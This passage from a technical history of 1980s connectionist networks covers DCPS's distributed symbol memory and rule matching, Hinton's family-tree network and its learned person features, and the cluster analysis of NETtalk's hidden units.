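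Storing several similar triples adds up these small overlaps. Every receptor of (F A P) has five other letters besides P in its third column. Storing one relative, such as (F A B), turns on 5/24 of these receptors, or 21%. Storing four relatives turns on 64% on average, and ten turn on 95%. Touretzky and Hinton measured the worst case, the absent triple with the most support:

| Triples stored | Stored triples very similar | Stored triples random | Stored triples with no letters in common |
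| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 69% | 45% | 43% |
| 5 | 86% | 49% | 47% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 55% |

With five similar triples stored, at least one absent triple therefore passes the 75% test. With random triples, this happens only after about 20 are stored. Touretzky and Hinton called the effect local blurring, because it can become unclear whether (F A P) is in the memory even when (G S Q) is clearly absent. Deleting triples has the opposite effect. After five similar triples had been deleted, a stored triple kept only 28% of its receptors, compared with 95% after five random deletions. They thought the limits of human short-term memory might have a similar cause.

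Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, worked out the mathematics of such memories. They called an item a "ghost" if all its units are on although nobody stored it. Suppose each of N units belongs to each item's pattern with probability s. A unit keeps an absent item from becoming a ghost only if it belongs to that item's pattern and none of the k stored items has turned it on. This has probability s(1 − s)^k, so the chance that no unit prevents the ghost is

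[1 − s(1 − s)^k]^N

With DCPS's values, s = 0.0138 and N = 2,000, and 48 stored triples, the chance that a given absent triple is a ghost is about 1 in 1.5 million. The chance of at least one ghost among all the absent triples is about 1%. Rosenfeld and Touretzky reported in *Scaling Properties of Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories* that the risk of a ghost in DCPS's own working memory reached 1% at 48 triples. This number of triples is much higher than 20 because a ghost needs all its receptors on, not 75% of them.

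Their formula gives a capacity of 51 for the best choice of s, so they concluded that building the fields from letter tables reduced capacity only slightly. However, DCPS's patterns vary less in size than the formula assumes, which makes ghosts rarer, so the comparison may understate the reduction.

### Matching and firing a rule

A typical rule in DCPS looks like this:

(=x A B) (=x C D) → +(G =x P) −(=x R =x)

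The variable =x can be any letter, but it must be the same letter throughout. If (F A B) and (F C D) are in memory, the rule adds (G F P) and deletes (F R F), but if memory holds (F A B) and (G C D), the rule must not fire. A conventional program can check that the letters match in a few lines of code, while DCPS uses four more groups of units to do it.

Two of these are clause spaces, one for each triple on the left side of the rule. Each clause space has 2,000 units, and the matching unit in working memory excites each one. The units in a clause space also inhibit one another, strongly enough that only about 28 can stay on, which is enough for one triple. The clause space therefore ends up holding one of the several triples in memory. Before it settles, it may hold a mixture, such as 15 receptors of one triple and 10 of another. Touretzky and Hinton noted that nothing in a conventional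 computer corresponds to this state.

The rule space has 40 units for each rule. A rule's units excite one another and inhibit those of other rules, so that one rule wins. For each half of a rule, about 115 clause units could take part in a match. Each rule unit connects to a random 40 of them per half, so no single unit holds the complete rule.

The bind space makes the variable stand for the same letter in both clauses. It has 333 units, each standing for three letters, so about 40 units stand for each letter. Each bind unit excites the clause units whose triples begin with one of its three letters, which pushes both clause spaces towards triples with the same first letter. When the units for F have won the competition, F has about 40 active units and every other letter has three or four.

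During a match, all these units influence one another until they settle. Touretzky and Hinton described the process with an energy measure that the physicist John Hopfield had introduced in 1982:

E = Σ s_i θ_i − Σ s_i s_j w_ij

Here s_i is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, θ_i is its threshold, w_ij is the weight between units i and j, and the second sum counts each pair once. Energy is low when units that excite each other are on together. Suppose connections are symmetric and units update one at a time, each turning on if its input exceeds its threshold and off otherwise. Then the energy never rises, and the network ends in a state where changing any one unit cannot lower it. Touretzky and Hinton chose the weights so that a correct match would have the lowest energy.

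The simple procedure often got stuck in a poor state when many partial matches were possible. They therefore made the units probabilistic, turning the network into what Hinton and his colleagues called a Boltzmann machine. A unit comes on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where g is the amount by which its input exceeds its threshold and T is a "temperature". Once the network has settled on the right rule, a unit for that rule has an input of about 175, which is 106 above its threshold. A unit for a rival rule that is half matched has an input of about −31, which is 100 below. At a temperature of 300, they would be on 59% and 42% of the time. At 33 the figures would be 96% and 5%. DCPS runs briefly at 300 to let many possibilities appear, then at 33 to choose among them, and finally close to zero.

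A final step tests the result by raising the thresholds. In a full match, every active unit has more support than it needs, so the pattern survives. In a partial match, such as (F A B) with (G C D), the bind units for F lack full support from one of the clause spaces and turn off. The units that depended on them then turn off too, and soon no units are active.

If the match succeeds, connections from the rule units back to working memory open briefly. The active rule units turn on the receptors for triples that the rule adds and turn off the receptors for triples that it deletes. The bind units control which of these connections work, so that the right letter replaces the variable.

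### Tests and failures

In the main test, DCPS ran a loop of six rules overnight and fired more than 1,000 times without an error. Working memory held two triples at a time, and each firing added one and deleted one. Small errors therefore didn't build up as the network rewrote its memory. But two triples are far too few to cause much blurring, so the run is weak evidence of how the system copes with a full memory. The largest rule set run by that point had 17 rules and used a slightly modified version of DCPS.

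Touretzky and Hinton also looked for cases that would make the network fail. In one, memory holds (J A A), (K B B), (K C C), (J D D), (M E E) and (M F F), and only the two triples beginning with M match a rule completely. (J A A) and (K B B) fit the two halves of another rule but have different first letters, while (J A A) and (J D D) have the same first letter but fit different rules. The clause spaces could hold 36 pairs of triples. Four of the wrong pairs have fairly low energy, and the network sometimes settles on one of them.

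Partly matching rules can also reinforce one another. Suppose four rules all begin with (=x J J), and (M J J) is in memory, but nothing in memory matches their other halves. A fifth rule requires (M R R) and (M S S), and both are present. The four failing rules compete with one another, but all support (M J J) in the first clause space, and the correct rule has to overcome their combined effect. Touretzky and Hinton had found this problem in the 1985 version and hoped that probabilistic settling would avoid it. In 1988 they still listed it among the situations that could prevent the system from finding the correct match.

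DCPS is only partly distributed. Each rule unit belongs to only one rule, because similar rules may call for opposite actions. If a rule with the conditions (=x A B) (=x C D) adds (H H H) and a rule with the conditions (=x B B) (=x C D) deletes it, any units they shared would both excite and inhibit the receptors of (H H H), and the effects would cancel. DCPS can also apply only one rule at a time, with one letter bound to its variable, because a rule and its letter are linked only by being active at the same time. Touretzky and Hinton saw this as support for Newell's idea that variable binding is one reason people think sequentially.

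### A code with a known key

Touretzky and Hinton knew what the units of DCPS stood for because they generated the letter tables before they built the network. They adjusted the tables by swapping letters between units until each triple had nearly the same number of receptors. They calculated the other weights and then tuned them by experiment. The network learned none of this, unlike a network Hinton trained in 1986, which learned its own distributed codes. Once the connections are in place, the simulation does not use the tables, but a person needs them to read the memory.

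An observer can't read the memory's contents without the tables. Touretzky and Hinton printed the state with (F A B) and (F C D) stored as a grid of 2,000 squares, 55 of them black, and the positions of the black squares mean nothing. *Symbol Structures in Connectionist Networks* (Touretzky and Derthick, 1987) calls the code distributed because an observer can't tell which triple a single active unit represents. Rosenfeld and Touretzky pointed out that even with the tables, a ghost looks exactly like a stored item, so telling them apart can require a record of what happened earlier. An observer can rule ghosts out only in some cases, such as when every item that seems to be present has at least one active unit to itself.

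An experimenter could reconstruct the tables by storing triples one at a time and recording which units came on, much as a physiologist maps a receptive field. But the experimenter would already have to know that the memory holds triples of letters, and in a trained network that is part of what the analyst is trying to find out. DCPS shows that a network can hold readable symbols without dedicating a unit to any of them, but it doesn't provide a method for reading a code that nobody designed.

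### BoltzCONS

Triples of letters can encode richer structures than isolated facts. *BoltzCONS* (Touretzky, 1986) used the same kind of memory to store stacks and trees. In the programming language Lisp, a list is a chain of cells, each holding an item and a pointer to the next cell. BoltzCONS gives each cell a name and stores it as a triple of name, item and next cell. The list (A B C D) becomes (p A q), (q B r), (r C s) and (s D nil), where nil marks the end.

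To move down the list from the first cell, BoltzCONS holds the pattern for q fixed in the group of units that represents cell names. The network then settles on the one stored triple that begins with q, and two other groups of units read out the remaining parts, B and r. Because any part of a triple can serve as the cue, the network can also follow pointers backwards, from a cell to the one that points to it. BoltzCONS therefore doesn't need a separate stack to find its way back through a tree, unlike an ordinary Lisp program, which can't follow pointers backwards directly. However, a Lisp program outside the network decided which step to take next, until Touretzky replaced that program with a modified version of DCPS.

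Touretzky and Derthick assessed BoltzCONS against a list of properties that good symbols should have. Its symbols can appear in several places at once, the network can store and retrieve them, and it can build new structures from them. But the patterns are arbitrary, so if one letter stood for "cat" and another for "dog", their patterns would be no more alike than those for "cat" and "Tuesday". The network therefore has no basis for generalising from cats to dogs, and this kind of generalisation is one of the main attractions of distributed representation.

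### What Touretzky concluded about symbols

In 1987 connectionists disagreed about whether symbols had any place in their theories. Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, divided them into three schools, following the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince. Implementational connectionists study how networks could carry out classical symbol processing, and Touretzky gave his own work with Hinton as an example. Eliminative connectionists reject symbolic descriptions. Revisionists expect networks to change the theory of symbol processing without overturning it. Touretzky called Smolensky's forthcoming article a sort of "Eliminativist Manifesto", though Smolensky's claim was that symbolic descriptions are inexact.

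Touretzky's own argument starts with a thermostat. The rule "If the temperature is below the set point, turn on the furnace" accurately describes its behaviour, which shows that a symbolic description can be correct even if the device contains no explicit rules. But a single unit can learn to do what a thermostat does, because it only has to tell which side of a line a pair of numbers falls on. In Touretzky's view, most trained networks of the time were larger versions of this unit. Their success showed that sorting or transforming patterns doesn't require symbol processing, but left open whether language and reasoning do.

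He thought they do, because people handle structures that nobody specified in advance. If John goes to a restaurant where Mary works, we expect Mary to bring the menu and John to read it. This requires something like variables for the customer and the waitress, which new people can fill.

The eliminativists argued that there is no reason to expect a trained network to have an exact description in symbols, because a learning procedure only reduces error. Touretzky thought computers were not a counterexample, even though their transistors don't look symbolic either. Engineers constrain the transistors to carry out a set of instructions, so a description in terms of those instructions leaves out nothing about the computation, whereas training imposes no such constraint. DCPS resembles the computer in this respect, since its designers chose the weights to make stable states correspond to rule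 matches. It is therefore good evidence that distributed networks can process symbols, but weak evidence that trained ones do.

Touretzky and Hinton admitted that DCPS could still be criticized as merely an inefficient implementation of a simple production system. Touretzky also accepted Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about networks with one unit per symbol, in which a unit for "P&Q" has no parts to take out and reuse. He thought they went too far in extending the complaint to distributed networks, and cited BoltzCONS as a counterexample. He suggested that further progress might require connectionists to rebuild the symbolic level in networks instead of rejecting it.

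## Hinton's family-tree network and the features it learned

The patterns in DCPS and BoltzCONS were arbitrary, so they gave the networks no basis for treating similar things alike. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) tried to make a network learn suitable patterns through training. Earlier networks had generalised sensibly only because an experimenter chose similar patterns for similar things. Hinton gave his network only facts relating one name to another, then examined its weights to see how training had grouped the names.

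The experiment was also relevant to a dispute about what a concept is. Structuralists define a concept by its relations to other concepts, which suggests a network with one unit per concept. Componential theorists define it as a set of features, which suggests one unit per feature. Feature theories account well for similarity, but Hinton thought they had little to offer on structured reasoning. His network received only relations, so it would have to learn any features from them.

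### Two families and 104 questions

Each family has 12 people in three generations. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria is married to James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife is Margaret, and Jennifer's husband is Charles. The Italian family has the same structure with different names.

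Hinton wrote the facts as triples of person 1, relationship and person 2, such as (Colin, has-father, James). There are 12 relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives the first two terms and must turn on the output unit for the third. If there are two right answers, as with Colin's aunts Margaret and Jennifer, both output units must come on. Counted this way, the two trees contain 104 facts. (Later papers count 112, because they list each aunt and uncle separately.)

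| Layer | Units | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 24 + 12 | One unit for each person and each relationship |
| Second | 6 + 6 | Learned codes for person 1 and for the relationship |
| Central | 12 | Combines the two codes |
| Fourth | 6 | Learned code for person 2 |
| Output | 24 | One unit for each person |

The input code is local, so any two people are equally similar at the start. Hinton chose this code so that the input would give no clues to the right features. All the information about person 1, who can be any of 24 people, then has to pass through only six units.

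He trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, with 1,500 sweeps through the set. By the end, every correct output unit was above 0.8 and every other one was below 0.2. He then tested it on the four remaining facts, counting an answer as correct if the right unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. He ran the procedure twice, starting from different random weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

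### Reading the person units

To interpret the six person units, Hinton drew their incoming weights as rectangles, white for excitatory and black for inhibitory, with the area showing the size of the weight. Each unit has two rows of 12 rectangles, with the weight from each English person directly above the weight from their Italian counterpart. People later called such pictures Hinton diagrams.

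The layout makes some features easy to spot, because a unit's two rows look different if it separates the families and the same if it ignores nationality. Hinton chose this arrangement, just as von der Malsburg chose the layout of the fibres in his model. The network would have behaved identically if Hinton had printed the names in alphabetical order.

The weights from the person units to the six second-layer units are unusually informative. Only one person unit is on at a time, and the six units receive no other input except any bias. A single weight therefore determines how active a unit is for a given person, so the 24 rectangles effectively list the unit's responses to all 24 people. Hinton called this the unit's receptive field "in the space of people". A single weight into the central layer would reveal less, because each unit there adds up 12 graded activities.

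He gave readings for three of the six:

- Unit 1 is mainly concerned with whether the person is English or Italian. Most of the other units ignore this.
- Unit 2 encodes generation. It has three levels, with the middle generation at an intermediate activity.
- Unit 6 encodes which branch of the family the person belongs to.

None of these features appears in the input. Most units don't encode nationality, so Colin's pattern is close to that of Alfonso, his Italian counterpart, and what the network learns about one family helps it with the other.

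The network must encode more about each person than these features, though. James and Charles are both English, in the middle generation and on Andrew and Christine's side of the tree, but they have different wives, so the network has to give them different patterns. Either the units that Hinton left unnamed separate them, or finer differences in the activity of the named units do.

### Why no person unit encodes sex

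None of the six person units encodes sex, although a person looking at these families would probably notice it before branch. Hinton traced this to the choice of relationships, because each of the 12 terms already determines the sex of person 2. A mother is always female, for example, and a nephew is always male. One of the six relationship units served only to predict the sex of person 2.

Christopher and Penelope show how little the sex of person 1 matters. They have the same son and daughter. Only Christopher has a wife and only Penelope has a husband, so any question that applies to both of them has the same answer. The network could give them identical patterns and still answer every question correctly. Hinton noted that a relationship such as "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode sex, because the answer would depend on whether person 1 was the husband or the wife.

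The fourth layer, by contrast, has to encode sex, because Colin and Charlotte are separate answers that need different patterns, and they differ only in sex. The same person can therefore have one set of features as the subject of a question and another as its answer. Hinton had argued for such role-specific codes on other grounds. For example, having a pattern for "John as agent", and not just one for John, helps to retrieve facts in which John is the agent.

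### Weight decay

Hinton also changed the training procedure "to make it easier to interpret the weights". After each weight change, the program shrank every weight by 0.2%. This weight decay amounts to penalising the sum of the squared weights as well as the error.

A weight that does nothing to reduce the error just keeps shrinking. At 0.2% a sweep it halves about every 350 sweeps, and after 1,500 it has 5% of its original size. All the weights started between −0.3 and 0.3, so a useless one would end up smaller than 0.015 and practically vanish from the diagram. A useful weight stops shrinking when the learning rule pushes it up as fast as decay pulls it down. With the settings Hinton used for all but the first 20 sweeps, this happens at roughly

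w ≈ −50 ∂E/∂w

where E is the error. A weight of 5, for example, is one where a slight increase would reduce the error at a rate of 0.1 per unit of weight. Large rectangles therefore mark the connections that matter most for the task.

Legible weights took longer to produce. Without weight decay, the network reached negligible error in 573 sweeps, but Hinton trained it with decay for 1,500 sweeps to get the weights in his diagram. Decay can also change the solution. Splitting one unit's weights equally between two units halves the sum of squares that decay penalizes, because (0.5w)² + (0.5w)² = 0.5w². Hinton warned that two units sometimes developed very similar weights for this reason. An analyst who found the same feature twice might think the repetition reflected an important fact about families, when the penalty had caused it.

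If a unit has no bias, a weight near zero leaves its output at 0.5. The network could use that value of unit 2 to mark the middle generation, so a tiny rectangle there wouldn't mean that the connection was useless.

### Micro-inferences

The person features are useful only if the rest of the network can make inferences from them. Hinton called each step a micro-inference, in which a unit uses some features of the known terms to infer some features of the missing one. In his example, a unit comes on when person 1 is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, and it then turns on the "old" feature for person 2.

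*Learning to predict the next word*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, gives another micro-inference: if person 1 is in generation 3 and the answer must be one generation up, person 2 is in generation 2. For the question (Colin, has-father, ?), Colin is English, so the answer is English, which rules out 12 of the 24 people. Colin is in generation 3 and a father is one generation up, which leaves the six English people in generation 2. A father is male, which leaves Arthur, James and Charles. Arthur and Charles are Colin's uncles, so the network needs at least one more micro-inference to separate fathers from uncles and leave only James.

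The generation step applies to questions about the father, mother, uncle or aunt of any of the four grandchildren, including Colin, which make up 16 of the 104 questions. Dedicating a unit to such a step uses the network's capacity better than dedicating a unit to each fact, and it also lets the network generalise. If the network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to represent her as old, the existing micro-inference will make it predict that her husband is old too.

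A symbolic program would find Colin's father by applying the rule given in the slides: if x has mother y, and y has husband z, then x has father z. The rule leads from Colin to his mother, Victoria, and then to her husband, James, with no ambiguity. The network instead combines several weak constraints in a single pass, without first looking up Colin's mother. Hinton and his co-authors describe this as intuiting the answer.

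Hinton compared the learning process to scientific work. Chemists had to group substances that look quite different under terms such as "acid" and "salt" before they could state laws about them, and exceptions to the laws helped them refine the terms. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because scientists wouldn't normally accept a theory made up of a very large number of statistical "laws" whose predictions took heavy computation to work out.

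### Describing a unit by the people who activate it

Hinton proposed describing a unit by listing the people for whom it is active. This avoids the objection that a network with a unit labelled "old" doesn't understand what "old" means. Under this description, each unit divides the 24 people into two sets, and a good representation is a collection of divisions that makes the regularities of the domain easy to express. He acknowledged that this is an idealisation. Unit 2 has three levels of activity, so its set has borderline members.

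Anyone can check a list. It also shows how little the labels depend on the training data, which contain nothing about age or countries. Unit 1 separates two groups of 12 people, and no fact includes people from both groups. If Hinton had called the families Red and Blue, the weights could have been exactly the same. Harnad's later complaint that such meanings exist only for a human reader applies to the word "Italian", but not to the division between the groups.

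But a list covers only the people on it. Hinton's own example of Jane requires more than a list, because the network's prediction about her husband depends on her being old, not on her membership in a fixed set of 24. A label such as "generation" is a prediction about how the unit would respond to new people once the network had learned about them, which makes it more useful than a list but also easier to get wrong.

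### How strong the evidence is

The reading of unit 1 is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are about 8.4 million ways to divide 24 people into two sets, so a unit with random responses would almost never separate the families cleanly. The other readings are less exact. Hinton judged the fit by eye and reported no measure of it, and a reader who considers several labels has several chances to find a match. He published the diagram for only one set of weights, so it doesn't show whether the other run had a single unit for nationality or spread that feature over several.

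In all four test cases that Hinton displayed, the network slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family. One would expect this if most of its units ignore nationality, so the outputs provide a check that doesn't depend on the weight diagram.

The test scores are less informative, because seven correct answers out of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to 99.7%, even if all eight results were independent. Still, guessing among 24 people would almost never produce that score, and simple association can't explain it either. Hinton pointed out that person 1 in each test had never occurred with the correct answer in training but had occurred with other answers, so a method based on direct correlations would favour the wrong people.

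The score also depends on which facts Hinton held out. If the answer is Colin or Charlotte, nationality, generation and sex are enough to identify the person. If the answer is someone in the middle generation, as it is for half of the 104 questions, those features leave three candidates.

Holding out four facts is also an easy test, since the network was trained on the other 96% of the data. Paccanaro and Hinton later acknowledged in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* that the 1986 network had trouble generalising when many facts were missing.

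A recent re-implementation, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, gives some idea of how much the results vary. Only six of its ten runs learned all the training facts, and the average test score was 1.9 out of 4. (The page wrongly gives Hinton's own score as 2 out of 4.) Nationality, generation and branch all appeared in the person code, but none of them had a unit to itself. Three units separated English from Italian, two of those also helped to separate the branches, and two other units tracked generation in opposite directions. The re-implementation uses a different activation function, a different error measure, a slightly different family tree and no weight decay, and any of these could explain the messier code. Still, the results suggest that the distinctions are easier to reproduce than the neat assignment of one to each unit.

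In Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview about his early career, Hinton recalled that with each new way of displaying a network "you discover that your beliefs about what was happening were wrong". Displaying the weights reveals different oddities from displaying the activities. For larger networks, researchers soon turned to cluster analysis, which groups activity patterns by a fixed procedure instead of by eye.

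Hinton wanted to say that the training facts implicitly contained the right way to generalise and that the network had extracted it, but he would have needed a general theory of how a set of examples should be used, and he knew of none. He could conclude only that the extracted structure agreed with the structure that people see in these families.

### Later work on the same problem

Paccanaro and Hinton returned to the two families with a method called linear relational embedding. It represents each person as a vector and each relationship as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrix for "father" by Colin's vector should give something close to James's vector. Minimising the distance alone doesn't work, because the program can bring it to zero by making every vector zero. They therefore maximised the probability of the right answer b compared with all the people v:

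P(b | Ra) = exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ_v exp(−‖Ra − v‖²)

Here a is the vector for person 1 and R is the matrix for the relationship. They gradually reduced the influence of the denominator during training. The system could generally complete all 112 facts even when 28 were left out of training. They reported that this was much better than both the 1986 network and FOIL, a program that learns symbolic rules, which Quinlan introduced in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (1990). When they used only three numbers per person, a plane could separate the English from the Italians and the third number was almost a feature for nationality, so a quite different learning method also produced that distinction.

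Paccanaro and Hinton also criticised the usual way of testing such systems. Combining 24 people with 12 relationships gives 288 questions, but 184 have no answer in the trees. The trees don't include Christopher's father, for instance. Hinton's 1986 tests included only questions with answers. Paccanaro and Hinton added a "don't know" response, and their system almost always gave it when a question had no answer.

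*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) addresses why training produces such features. It analyses networks whose units pass on their total input without a threshold or a logistic curve. Such a network can only compute a linear function, but it learns in a nonlinear way. When the data have a hierarchy, the network learns the broadest distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

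A chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output shows how this can happen. If the weights are a and b, the output is ab times the input. Suppose the correct multiple is s, and let u = ab. If a and b start out equal, gradual training gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product hardly changes at first, because u is small, and then rises quickly towards s. Starting from u = 0.01, it gets halfway to s in 0.75 units of time if s is 4, but takes 2.3 units if s is 1. The network therefore learns strong regularities well before weak ones, and in hierarchical data the broad distinctions are the strong regularities.

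*Analogies Emerge from Learning Dyamics in Neural Networks*, by Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland, extended this kind of linear analysis to pairs of analogous tasks, like Hinton's two families. They found that networks commonly extract the structure that the tasks share, which makes it less likely that the overlap between the English and Italian patterns was a chance result of one run.

However, the linear theory doesn't justify interpreting hidden units one at a time. In a linear network, the hidden units can be mixed together without changing the outputs, as long as the next layer of weights undoes the mixing. The theory can therefore predict which distinctions a layer will contain, but not that any one unit will represent nationality. Logistic units rule out most such mixing, as Feldman argued for units with thresholds, but that alone doesn't guarantee that each unit will have one nameable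 feature.

### A "little language model"

In 1986 Hinton described the task as completing propositions. He now describes it as predicting the next word, which is the same task if "Colin has-aunt" counts as the start of a three-word sentence. The lecture slides connect the two descriptions through Yoshua Bengio's later network for predicting words in ordinary text. Like Hinton's network, Bengio's converts each word into a learned pattern and uses the patterns of the preceding words to predict the next one. A network with learned features can use the similarity between "cat" and "dog", or between "garden" and "yard", which a method that only counts three-word sequences can't do.

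In recent talks, Hinton has emphasized the network's link to large language models. Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, reports that he called them descendants of his "little language model" of 1985 in a conference speech. Hinton said he had introduced it as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as language technology. He put its size at around 1,000 weights, though the published layer sizes give 576, plus 54 biases if every unit above the input has one. According to the abstract of his June 2025 lecture, posted on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, the model was small enough for people to inspect its features and how they worked together.

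The family-tree network resembles current language models in that prediction errors shape the features that stand for words. But the 1985 network had only 36 input words and sentences of one fixed form, and it had no counterpart to the attention mechanism that current models use to relate words across a long text. Hinton also told the 2024 audience that large language models are the best model we have of how people understand language, which is a much stronger claim than the family-tree network can support. In 1986 he had called back-propagation "highly implausible" as a model of learning in real neural networks, partly because it uses all the connections backwards, and offered it only as a demonstration of what gradual error reduction can achieve.

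## NETtalk and the statistical analysis of hidden units

Hinton could describe each of his person units by its activity for all 24 people. That approach doesn't work for NETtalk, which converts English spelling into pronunciation and has about 17 billion possible inputs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, instead averaged the activities of its whole hidden layer and grouped the averages with a standard statistical procedure. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, explained that researchers could often work out what the hidden units in small networks did by looking at weights and activities, but that this was difficult or impossible with hundreds of hidden units and tens of thousands of weights, so statistical methods had become necessary.

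### From spelling to sound

English spelling mixes rules with exceptions. The "a" is long in "brave", "gave" and almost every other word ending in "ave", but not in "have". DECtalk, a commercial speech system of the time, looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied rules to the rest. NETtalk has neither. Text moves through a window seven letters wide, and at each step the network has to produce the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, for the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context. For example, the five letters of "phone" should give /f/, silence, /o/, /n/ and silence, where the slashes mark phonemes.

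Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. The 203 input units, seven of which are on at a time, feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Unlike the local input code, the output code is distributed, with 21 units for features of articulation, such as whether a sound is voiced or nasal, and five for stress and syllable boundaries. The program compares the output with the code for every phoneme and picks the closest.

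Sejnowski and Rosenberg counted 18,629 weights. There are 18,320 connections, and the rest are thresholds, one for each of the 309 units. (The count includes thresholds for the input units, which have no use for them.)

Popular Science's *From the archives* describes Sejnowski playing a recording in which garbled sound gradually became ten distinct words. He told the audience that the computer had "taught itself to pronounce English text overnight", and they applauded. But Sejnowski and Rosenberg had trained the network by ordinary back-propagation, supplying the correct phoneme for every letter, and they used DECtalk to turn its phonemes into sound.

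One of the training texts was a transcript of a first-grader's informal speech. After 50 passes through 1,024 words, the network got 95% of the phonemes right, and 78% of those in the next 439 words from the same child. Another network, with 120 hidden units, reached 98% on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary. Without further training it got 77% on the whole dictionary of 20,012 words, and five passes through the dictionary raised this to 90%.

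These percentages are for phonemes, and the percentages for whole words were much lower. Rosenberg's version of NETtalk got 90% of the phonemes right in 1,000 new words, but only 49% of the words. The hidden units account for only part of the accuracy. A network with direct connections from input to output and no hidden units scored 82% on the 1,000 common words, compared with 95% for the 80-unit network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed.

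Sejnowski and Rosenberg argued that NETtalk was too small to have memorised the dictionary. Random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight barely affected its performance, so they estimated that four bits were enough to specify each weight. By that estimate the network holds about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary takes nearly 2,000,000. But the network they analysed had learned only 1,000 words, which would take about 100,000 bits at the same number of bits per word. The size argument is therefore weak for that network, and the scores on new words are better evidence that such networks learn regularities.

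### Activity in single units

Sejnowski and Rosenberg started by looking at single units. For each letter of each word, they drew the activities of all 80 hidden units as white squares, with larger squares for higher activity. For a typical input, about 16 of the 80 units were highly active, and most of the others were nearly off. They concluded that the code was neither local, with only a few units active, nor "holographic", with every unit taking part.

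Many units were highly active only for certain letters, certain sounds or certain pairings of the two. A few were easy to label, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. The average unit also can't be a detector for one letter in the middle of the window if a fifth of the units are highly active for the average input. In that case, the average unit is highly active for a fifth of the inputs, but "e", the most common letter in English, makes up only about an eighth of ordinary text.

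Reading the weights is also harder than in the family-tree network, where a single weight showed how a unit responded to a given person. A hidden unit in NETtalk adds up seven weights, one for each letter in the window. A large positive weight from a "c" in the middle doesn't mean the unit activates for "c", because the weights from the neighbouring letters may cancel it.

### Averages for 79 letter-sound pairs

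Sejnowski and Rosenberg suspected that pairings of letters and sounds were the main principle behind the hidden code. For example, "c" pronounced /k/ and "c" pronounced /s/ are two different pairs. For each pair, they averaged the activity of each hidden unit over every occurrence in the training words. This gave one vector of 80 numbers for each of the 79 pairs.

Averaging makes the data manageable but discards differences between contexts. A unit with an average of 0.5 for "c" pronounced /k/ might be at 0.5 in every word, or fully on in half of them and off in the others. The choice of pairs also restricts what the analysis can find. For instance, NETtalk has to produce stress as well as phonemes, but the averages mix stressed and unstressed vowels, so a group of units that tracked stress would be hard to detect.

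### How hierarchical clustering works

Hierarchical clustering starts with every vector in a group of its own. It then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left, and the record of merges forms a tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points:

d(p, q) = √Σ(p_i − q_i)²

Here p_i and q_i are the activities of hidden unit i in the two vectors. Suppose a network has only three hidden units and produces these made-up averages:

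| Letter and word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "a" in "bat" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "a" in "bake" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "e" in "bet" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "t" in "test" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The two "a" vectors differ only in unit 2, by 0.2, and no other pair is as close, so they merge first. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their two most distant members. The "e" vector is 0.6 from one "a" and 0.4 from the other, so its distance from the "a" group is 0.6. The "t" vector is 1.13 from "e" and 1.28 from the more distant "a", so "e" joins the "a" group next, at 0.6, and "t" joins last, at 1.28. The tree separates the consonant from the vowels and, within the vowels, "e" from "a".

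Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any data, including data with no real groups, and the tree can depend on the linkage rule. Suppose one hidden unit has activities of 0.05, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95 for four items. Complete linkage merges the first two items, then the last two, which suggests two groups. Single linkage, which uses the distance between the nearest members, adds the items one at a time and suggests a gradual series. An analyst should check whether other methods produce the same grouping.

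### Vowels and consonants

The tree for NETtalk's 79 vectors separated vowels from consonants completely, and the two groups were organised differently. Vowels grouped next by letter, so different pronunciations of "a" tended to be close together. Consonants followed what Sejnowski and Rosenberg called a mixed strategy, based more on how similar they sounded. (In a later chapter, *Learning and Representation in Connectionist Models* (1988), they said simply that consonants grouped by sound.)

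The vowel-consonant distinction had also appeared early in training. At that stage the network produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. This fits the later theory of linear networks, which predicts that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones. After training, few of the remaining errors confused a vowel with a consonant. A more typical error was confusing the "th" sounds in "thesis" and "these", which differ only in voicing.

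Some of this structure was already in the output code that the researchers had chosen. The targets for /b/ and /d/ both turn on the units for voiced and stop, and differ only in that /b/ is labial and /d/ is alveolar. The vowels in "Pete" and "bit" share a tongue height and a position. But /b/ shares only one unit with the vowel in "Pete", because the same unit stands for "labial" in consonants and for a front position in vowels. Vowels therefore already resembled each other in the training targets, as did consonants. A network trained to produce these codes might well acquire a similar arrangement in its hidden layer.

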